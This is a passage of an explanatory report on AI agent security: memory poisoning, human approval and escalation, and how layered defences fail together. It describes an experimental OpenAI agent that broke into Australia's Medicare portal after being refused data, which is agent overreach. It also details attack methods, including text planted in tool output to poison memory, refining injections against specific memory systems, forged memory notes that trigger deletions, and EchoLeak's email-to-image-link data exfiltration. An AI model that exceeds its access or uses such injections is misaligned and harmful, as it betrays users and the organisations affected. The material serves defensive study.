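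*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems over longer periods. Its benchmark links tasks from AgentDojo into 155 trajectories of up to 60 sessions each. The agent starts each task afresh but keeps its memory. Of the trajectories, 93 stay within one kind of work, such as banking or travel, 31 mix the kinds, and 31 begin with a long history of harmless conversations. The attacker gets one chance, normally in the first session, to plant text at the end of a tool's output.

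The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 single-domain trajectories. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary planted text, and the second is for planted text that another model refined using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs.

| Memory system | Wrote it | Retrieved it in a later task | Acted on it once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
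|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |

The retrieval column already includes trajectories in which the write failed, so the share of later tasks affected is just the third column multiplied by the fourth.

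Graphiti stored nearly all the poison but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It stores whole episodes, but its searches return short facts extracted from them. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the facts returned to the agent omitted it. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before it stores anything, which may be why it lost more of the poison at that stage. Neither company seems to have designed these features to stop an attacker, and more of the poison got past Mem0's extraction when the text was refined.

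A test that covered only the first session would have missed much of the planted instruction's effect. With refined text, the Graphiti agent obeyed the instruction immediately in 4% of trajectories and the Mem0 agent in 10%. In later sessions, the instruction affected 30% of Graphiti trajectories and 40% of Mem0 trajectories.

Poison can also spread within the memory when an agent acts on a planted instruction and records what it did. The new record then supports the old one. With ordinary text in A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these new records, and with refined text, 63% did. Deleting the original entry may therefore not stop the attack.

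The benchmark changed the model that runs the agent and the model that manages its memory at the same time, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the model under test, it was also the judge. The ranking of the systems held only partly across three other models, although A-MEM and Memora remained among the most affected and Graphiti the least.

### Whether a full memory protects

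Most demonstrations of memory poisoning start with little or nothing in the memory, which helps the attacker. In 2025 Dong and colleagues introduced MINJA, an attack on agents that share one memory between users. An ordinary user sends ordinary-looking queries that lead the agent to store its own misleading answers as examples for later use. The attack reportedly planted its records more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

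Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned how far those rates would hold in a deployed system. They tested an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attack tries to make the agent look up one patient under another's number. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the agent's memory started empty, and 6.67% of the time when it already held six genuine records, only two of them about the patient in question. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 53% to zero.

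The agent retrieved only three records from memory, so genuine records could displace the false ones. When it retrieved ten, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That is plausible for their set-up, but the evidence comes from one pair of patients, two older models and a retrieval method that counts the letters by which two texts differ. The attacker also did not try to reword the false records so that they would outrank the genuine ones, a step that Pulipaka and colleagues included in their attack.

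MemoryDojo offers a stronger test because it put about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack and used the refined kind of planted text. With that history, the share of later tasks affected fell to about 5% for A-MEM and Memora, and to zero for Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable. But each trajectory contains many tasks, and the poison still took effect at least once in 45% of Memora's trajectories. A full memory therefore makes any one conversation safer but does not reliably protect a customer who returns many times.

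### Why one attack can score 100% and 1%

An attack's measured success rate also depends on its wording and on what counts as success. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested file-management agents with a deletion tool. The agent's memory contained a genuine instruction to preserve a project folder and a forged instruction, with an impressive claim of authority, to delete it. The permissive system prompt directed the agent to consult its memory and did not prohibit deletion. With one fixed wording of the forged instruction, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial.

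Leong then tried 50 wordings on 29 models under the same permissive policy. The average success rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule set before the experiment.

The 100% figure describes three especially susceptible models, whereas the average includes models that never made a harmful call. The fixed record also named the folder to delete, while none of the 50 varied ones did, so the models had to choose a folder themselves and often chose the project folder's parent. On a real computer, deleting the parent folder would normally delete the project too, but the scoring rule counted only calls that named the project folder. The average is 12.9% if calls on the parent folder also count, and 20.2% if every deletion call counts.

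Leong chose the broader rules after seeing the data, which is usually a reason for caution, but 12.9% is still the more sensible measure of danger to the project. The corrected version of the study, from October 2026, no longer reports 1.21% alone. The backend was simulated, so all of these figures refer to attempted deletions.

The contrast shows that a single rate can't describe how vulnerable agents are to forged memories. The rate for the fixed record is close to a worst case, which matters if an attacker can practise. The average depends on which models and wordings were tested, and it hides large differences. Under the 12.9% rule, 46 of the 50 wordings worked at least once on GPT-4.1-mini. None worked on eight other models, but that doesn't protect a shop that uses GPT-4.1-mini.

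A stored note may not need a forged claim of authority to trigger a deletion. In separate trials with no preservation record, a note from a colleague casually asked for a deletion and gave a reason. All ten models tested made deletion calls, each in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials. Nothing prohibited the deletion, so the models weren't disobeying, but the result suggests that agents will act on an unverified request simply because they find it in memory.

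### Evidence from real use

Companies have tried to influence assistants' memories for commercial reasons. In February 2026 Microsoft's Defender security researchers described what they call AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days they found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies written to alter an assistant's memory, typically so that it would treat the company as a trusted source. Many were built into web buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with the company's prompt already filled in.

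The finding shows that businesses are making such attempts, but not that any of them worked, because Microsoft counted prompts rather than assistants that stored the instruction or later recommended anything because of it. The laboratory results give some reason to expect that a few attempts succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial manipulation among the easiest goals to plant, perhaps because "the user prefers this brand" looks like the kind of fact a memory is meant to store.

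Memory boundaries can also fail less visibly, when software summarises a long conversation. The model that writes the summary receives the user's words, tool outputs and web pages together, and it isn't usually instructed to treat them differently. A third party's request can therefore appear in the summary as part of the plan. Dash and colleagues tested planted text that repeated its claim so that the summariser would treat it as important. The text reached long-term memory in 45% of cases with OpenClaw and 85% with Hermes. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own disclosure about instructions in context summaries.

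### What the defences cost

Poisoned entries can be hard to screen out before they reach memory because they often contain no instruction to detect. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs of injection, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience.

Labelling the source of a text works well for some models and much less well for others. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside documents in markers that identified them as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from them. For memories about the assistant's behaviour, this cut GPT-5.5's write rate from 99.8% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4's only from 99.4% to 69.6%. Optimising the warning's wording at first cut Kimi K2.6's write rate from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers developed the attack against that warning. The warning did not stop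 models from saving what users directly asked them to save. Deciding what to save is harder when a user forwards a courier's message and asks the assistant to remember the new delivery date, because the user is asking it to save someone else's content.

Code can enforce labels more strictly. Leong's prototype required a valid cryptographic signature on each memory record, and it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model saw them. The code worked as designed, as expected of a deterministic check, but a valid signature doesn't show that a record is true. If the shop's own summariser misreads a courier's note and signs the summary, the false record will pass. In 42 further trials, an agent with valid permission for a limited set of files was open to manipulation, and 31 of the trials ended in a deletion within that set.

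Another option is to ask the user before saving anything. None of these studies tested that directly, but one result gives reason for doubt. Dash and colleagues included planted text that makes a user's routine "yes" to something the trigger for writing to memory. This class had the highest write rate on OpenClaw, 68%. A confirmation request would have to show the exact words to be stored, separately from any other question, and a customer who sees one in every conversation will soon stop reading it. Confirmation also suits only some facts. Lena can confirm that she prefers email, but her confirmation doesn't establish that the shop owes her free returns.

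Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can do harm. In MemoryDojo's mixed-domain trajectories, the false memory's effect faded over time in four of the systems even without expiry dates, but in Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. An expiry date would help in Letta, unless the agent had copied the false memory into new entries with later dates before then. Expiry also removes true information, so Lena would have to repeat her preferences.

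Sunil and colleagues combined expiry with a trust score for each memory entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect trust score, and in the simulated retrieval that followed, reducing trust with age filtered out none of them.

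The most direct protection against an attack by another customer is to give each customer a separate memory store. MINJA needs a shared memory, so it couldn't cross from one account to another. But the assistant also couldn't use what it learned from one customer's broken kettle to help the next customer, and the hospital agent shared its memory to allow that kind of learning. The shop could let staff approve general lessons for a common store, though this would take up their time. Separate stores wouldn't stop the gift message, which enters Lena's own memory. Separating memory by type of task might help a little, since in four of MemoryDojo's five systems, poison aimed at one kind of task sometimes took effect during another.

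Combining defences against memory poisoning gives the best measured results. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. Without a defence, poisoned memories produced the attacker's result 62.6% of the time. Checking new entries for consistency with existing ones reduced this to 20.1%. Adding a filter for unusual entries and giving less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval reduced it further to 10.7%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

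Most of the remaining failures came from entries that look harmless when the assistant stores them. Some attacks split a false claim into several plausible facts that mislead only in combination. Others plant a rule that applies only in a particular situation, such as the end of the month. The combined defence let through 3.9% of attacks that used a single openly harmful record, 11.6% of those that split a claim and 14.2% of those that planted a conditional rule.

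The small loss of accuracy may also understate the drawbacks of a consistency check. The ordinary tasks measured whether the agent could still answer correctly when nobody had planted a false update, but not how often the check would reject a true one. If Lena moves house, for example, the check could reject her new address because it contradicts the old one, just as an attacker's would.

The shop can avoid part of this trade-off by limiting what the assistant uses its memory for. A wrong entry about whether Lena likes phone calls causes little harm, so the assistant can store such preferences freely and let her correct them. Her address, her entitlement to a refund and any exception a colleague has granted belong in the shop's own records, where changes require a login or a member of staff. The tools should check those records regardless of what the memory contains.

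## Why does escalation to people fail?

The shop's records can show what Lena paid for her kettle, but not whether it arrived cracked. A business escalates questions like that to a person. For escalation to work, someone or something has to raise the case, the case has to reach a person who can judge it, and that person has to act in time. It involves three different handovers:

- **Assistant to user.** Software asks a person to approve an action before it happens. In the shop, the human colleague gets a permission prompt for any refund above £60.
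- **Detector to reviewers.** The company that provides the model flags an account, perhaps because a customer has written violent threats about a courier, and an employee reads the conversation.
- **Provider to outsiders.** The provider tells the police about the threats, or tells another organisation that one of its models has got into that organisation's systems.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

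The company contrasts this with users' responses to Claude's work plans, which they reject 39% of the time. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting the job done another way. A plan is also easier to judge than a command that interrupts the work.

Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine,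 but approving it lets any code inside the script run. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people file them only when something goes wrong.

Software that learns from a user's past approvals could make escalation less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that treats 50 quick clicks on "allow" as a preference would permanently allow actions that the user may have approved only because they were tired.

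### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic also measured how often people stop a command that is plainly dangerous. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

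Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late group.

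The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted, and a programmer with a year's work at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being watched. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have stopped. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could do several times better and still miss most of them.

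Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

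### An independent study of people who don't write software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

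One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on the ten actions that a model had picked out. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
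| The person, for actions a model picks out | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules, with prompts for "ask" | 11 | 67% | 40% |

The model in the second group picked out all seven overreaching actions, so every case that needed a decision reached a person, but people approved nearly half of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not visibly improve their judgement, though the simulation took only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to set in.

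Of the three designs, rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to make decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide in the middle of the task. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants reported similarly high control under all three designs, so an operator can't judge a prompt by whether users feel in control.

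Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight and may have wanted it to. Excluding that action lowers the first group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. Yan, who worked alone and without an ethics board, also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so that group's poor result needs to be replicated.

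People in this study stopped far more actions than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and they had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions were overreach. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so close reading feels like wasted effort.

### Why asking about everything can be less safe

Older research on permission screens found much the same behaviour. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work from 2010 and 2012 in which few people read or understood the permissions an app requested, and people accepted dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. It argues that agents' requests are harder still to judge, because the action itself may not contain the information a reviewer needs. A £55 refund looks ordinary to the shop employee reviewing it unless the approval prompt also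 shows that it is the customer's fourth this month.

A reviewer's attention is also limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as cases arrive and finds that sending them every case can be less safe than sending them fewer. The paper assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it in real reviewers.

Suppose the shop receives 200 refund claims a day, ten of them dishonest. A colleague who checks all 200 has about two minutes for each and might spot two of the ten. If software sends her only the 40 most suspicious claims, she has ten minutes for each. If those 40 include eight of the dishonest claims, she might spot six. But the gain depends on how well the software chooses. If the 40 included only two dishonest claims, she could spot at most two, the same as before, and the shop would pay the other eight without anyone looking at them.

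An attacker can also use up the reviewer's attention by sending many doubtful cases and hiding the one that matters among them.

### Three blocks in a row, or nobody there

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. Anthropic instructs it not to try to get around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user.

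This rule catches an agent that keeps pushing, but it does nothing about a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows. Suppose an agent keeps attempting something dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of attempts, its measured rate for overeager actions. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of the first three would get through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent may repeat the same blocked command or find a version that the classifier judges differently. The calculation still shows why limiting blocked attempts can't make up for a high miss rate.

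When a case does reach the user, three blocks in a row should give them more reason to look closely than one prompt among hundreds. Anthropic hasn't published how well people judge these cases, so it isn't clear how much the extra warning helps.

Sometimes there is no user present. Programmers can run Claude Code in "headless" mode, without a screen, for example as an overnight job. Nobody is there to respond, so the software ends the process. Failing closed like this is sensible, but it is safe only if the work can stop at any point. If the shop's assistant had cancelled Lena's order and then stopped before refunding her, she would have neither a kettle nor her money. To prevent this, the shop would need to make the cancellation and refund a single step, or record the unfinished job for someone to complete in the morning.

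### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

Unlike a user answering a permission prompt, a provider's reviewers have time to read. But they see only the conversation, and they may not be able to identify the person at risk.

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detectors flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described gun violence, and OpenAI banned the account. Staff debated whether to contact Canadian police but did not, according to the TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees took part in the debate. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

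On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that she killed her mother and half-brother at their home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, where police later found her dead. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

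OpenAI said the account's activity hadn't met its threshold for a referral. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

The detector worked, and the case reached people who took it seriously, but it was not passed on to the police. The threshold for doing so required an imminent risk, which is difficult to establish from a chat log even when a reviewer finds the contents credible and alarming. The reviewers also had only some of the relevant information. Local police had already been to the user's family home after she started a fire, and the games platform Roblox held a mass-shooting simulation that she had made. Nobody had connected these facts with the chats.

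Banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account was a weak substitute for a referral. The ban blocked one account but didn't warn anyone, and she evaded it by using a second. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had released her name.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew that she was unstable, and it isn't known what they would have done with the chats eight months before the shooting. But a referral would have given them a chance to connect the chats with what they knew.

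### Where to set the threshold

After the attack, OpenAI wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, promising stronger procedures for contacting police, a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement and better detection of banned users who return. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports the company's claim that, under rules it had already changed, the messages would have gone to the police. The letter, as quoted by Castanet, still uses the phrase "an imminent and credible risk", so the change may be more in how staff apply those words than in the words themselves. The claim is also easy to make now that everyone knows which account mattered.

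British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. The province alleges that the company failed to warn police after flagging the conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

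There are serious objections to a lower threshold for referring users to the police. OpenAI argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, and that referrals intrude on privacy. People also write about violence because they are working on a novel, frightened of someone else or briefly angry. If users expect a chatbot's owner to call the police, some may stop talking about violent thoughts, including people whom a conversation might have steered towards help.

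Over-reporting is hard to avoid because attackers are rare, and detectors have the same problem with rare events. As an invented example, suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Reviewers might refer 100 accounts to the police under a strict threshold, including one of the five, or 5,000 under a loose one, including four. With the loose threshold, the police would have 4,996 reports about people who would not attack anyone, and might give each report so little time that they missed the four. Nobody outside the companies can say what the real numbers are.

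A police force could compare a report with its own records before deciding whether to visit, which would have been useful where officers had already dealt with a fire. This would cause less distress than a visit, but it would still give the police the names of thousands of innocent people. A provider could reasonably accept that for credible threats against identifiable people but not for violent talk in general. Whatever the threshold, someone has to be able to reconsider a case when new information arrives, and a ban makes that less likely because it ends the conversation.

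### The Australian Medicare portal

Telling an affected organisation about a breach should be easier than deciding whether to report a person, because the breach has already happened and the organisation usually wants to know. In 2026, OpenAI still took nearly three months to tell the Australian government that one of its models had broken into a government website.

The agent was an experimental internal model that OpenAI was running in training and evaluation without the full safeguards of its public products, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had given it a research question about public spending on medicines. After the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service refused it some information, the model gained access to the server and ran commands on it. The service holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI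 found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. Dates are in Australian time, so some accounts put the breach on 18 June.

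| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 1 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 8 |

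More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it only because it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. The government's own systems hadn't raised an alarm either. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why.

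OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its report was still inaccurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials (such as passwords and keys), but its later statement said that the model had retrieved some. Checking first does have some value, because a false report wastes the recipient's time and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind.

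The company also chose a slow route, describing a "security vulnerability" in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that staff checked that mailbox once a day and that the email waited about 36 hours. A weekend then passed before they began to validate it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister in person on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach.

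In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to notify people early, with partial information and through several channels. He also agreed that without the email the breach might never have come to light. Anthropic told the inquiry that it would notify the authorities within days.

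Early notice seems clearly right here because a false alarm risked much less harm than a delay. If OpenAI had written on 13 August that a model had probably entered the portal, and had been wrong, Services Australia would have lost a few days' work. Because OpenAI waited, a server that would run a stranger's commands stayed open to anyone else who found the weakness. In an early message, a company can separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and say when it will send the next update. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for how the company handled its response.

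### Making review worth having

The easiest improvement is to stop asking people questions that code can answer. The shop's software already has a record of whether an order belongs to the customer and what he paid, so it can reject a false claim without involving the colleague. Anthropic has similarly moved some decisions out of the prompt. Its classifier is now meant never to approve sending secrets outside the system, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

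For the cases that remain, the prompt should show the relevant facts next to the decision. In the shop, these are the price paid, any earlier refunds, the photograph of the kettle and the text exactly as the model read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone, which would help the colleague spend her time on payments she couldn't get back. It also cautions that more information doesn't always make oversight easier, so the prompt shouldn't just reproduce the log. The software then has to carry out exactly what she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. The shop can prevent this by tying each approval to one order, amount and account.

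Better prompts may not be enough. Yan's participants approved many overreaching actions even after reading clear descriptions. The shop can test its own colleague by occasionally adding false claims to her queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers, and counting how many she stops. If she stops one in seven, the shop shouldn't treat her as a control.

Each kind of case also needs a named owner, a deputy and a deadline. The Australian email went to a mailbox, so no named person had to answer it by a set time. If the colleague hasn't decided on a refund by the next afternoon, the case should pass to her deputy. The refund shouldn't be approved automatically, because a customer could then get paid by making a claim just before a holiday. We have little experimental evidence that owners and deadlines improve decisions about AI systems, but they at least let people see when a case is stuck.

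While a case waits, the system should stay in the state that does the least harm. For a refund, the shop can hold the money, tell Lena when to expect an answer and let the assistant keep helping her with other things. Code can limit the number of open claims per customer so that nobody can fill the queue.

A threat against a courier can't safely be put on hold in the same way. The shop can suspend the customer's account, but that doesn't make the courier any safer, and the model's provider may not know which courier the customer means. The shop does know, so it needs someone on call who can take the courier off the route and ring the police that day, without waiting for the provider's reviewers to decide.

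## How do gaps in separate layers combine into a breach?

A fraudulent claim reaches the shop's colleague only after the detector has passed the email and the model has acted on it. The claims that get past both controls may also be the hardest for her to judge, so layered controls can be much weaker than their separate miss rates suggest.

### Multiplying miss rates

Take three layers that miss shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ of attacks. If a miss by one layer has no bearing on whether the others miss, the layers are independent, and the chance that all three miss is the product of their miss rates:

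P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let through only one in 1,000. This is the usual argument for defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect controls.

The formula fails if some attacks are hard for every layer. Suppose 2% of attacks are hard, perhaps because they read like ordinary business, and each layer misses 90% of these but only 8% of the rest. Each layer's average miss rate is

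0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 8% ≈ 9.6%

Independence would predict that 0.096³, or about 0.09%, of attacks get past all three layers. Calculating the hard attacks and the rest separately gives the true figure:

0.02 × 0.9³ + 0.98 × 0.08³ ≈ 1.5%

That is roughly 17 times higher. The table follows 10,000 attacks through the layers.

| | Sent | Past one layer | Past two | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
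| Hard attacks | 200 | 180 | 162 | 146 |
| Other attacks | 9,800 | 784 | 63 | 5 |
| All attacks | 10,000 | 964 | 225 | 151 |
| Prediction if layers were independent | 10,000 | 964 | 93 | 9 |

The first layer misses 9.6% of the attacks it receives, the second misses 23% and the third misses 67%. The three layers are equally good, but each removes mostly easy attacks, so the later ones receive a harder mixture. The general formula allows for this:

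P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given 1 and 2 missed)

A supplier usually publishes a detector's miss rate across all the attacks the supplier tested. The shop needs the miss rate for attacks that get past its existing controls, and that rate may be much higher.

This also affects which improvement the shop should buy, because a weaker control can be more useful than a stronger one if its weaknesses differ from those of the existing layers. Adding a fourth layer like the others would reduce the 151 successful attacks only to about 132. If the layers failed independently, it would cut them tenfold. Replacing the third layer with one that misses half of the hard attacks and 20% of the rest would leave only about 94 successful attacks, even though the new layer would miss 21% of all attacks, twice as many as the old one.

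The 2% figure describes a mixture of attacks from many people, but an attacker who learns which kind is hard to catch can send only that kind, and 73% of those get through. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly sharp increase in tests of a pipeline, where existing attacks had a 0% success rate and an attack designed for the pipeline's layers had a 71% success rate.

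### What makes layers fail together

A developer may build the assistant and its detector on the same base model, a general-purpose model that companies train further for particular jobs. If that model learned to treat anything that sounds like a legal notice as genuine, a false notice might both steer the assistant and get past the detector. An outage can also disable two detectors at once if both rely on the same supplier. If they fail open, content then passes through unchecked.

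The risk from a shared base model is plausible, but its size has to be measured for each pair of models. A suggestive case comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of misbehaving OpenAI agents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts, and about 5% of the agents ran on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't report a comparison with another company's model, so shared training may not be the reason.

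Two controls can also fail together because they read the same text. A courier's note that causes the shop's assistant to change a payment account may mislead the critic too, if the critic reads the note. Claude Code reduces this risk by withholding the agent's prose and tool outputs from its classifier. McKenzie and colleagues also kept the user's message from their output classifier, so that a jailbreak that got past the input classifier couldn't directly reach the output classifier.

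A shared credential, such as a password or access key, can cause several controls to fail together, even if none of them uses a model. The shop's assistant runs on one service account. If that account can also edit the detector's settings and delete log entries, an attacker who takes it over can issue refunds, switch off the screening and erase the evidence. The detector and the log would look like separate protections in a design document, even though both depend on that credential staying secure.

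People also make layers depend on each other when they relax one because they trust another. After buying a better detector, the shop might raise its automatic refund limit from £60 to £200 to save the colleague's time. That could be reasonable for honest customers, but the limit also caps the loss when the detector misses a dishonest email. Such an email could now obtain £200 without anyone looking at it, up from £60.

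### EchoLeak, layer by layer

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and company files. The security company Aim Security developed a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case in *EchoLeak* from public material but didn't reproduce the attack.

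The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal files. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image without a click, which sent the data to the attacker.

| Control | What should have happened | Why it didn't |
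|---|---|---|
| Limits on combining sources | Copilot keeps a stranger's email out of an answer about internal files | Copilot put both into the same context |
| Injection classifier | The classifier flags the email | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| Link filter on answers | The filter removes links to outside sites | It recognised one standard way of writing a link but missed another |
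| List of sites that may supply images | The browser refuses to contact the attacker's site | The list included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request |
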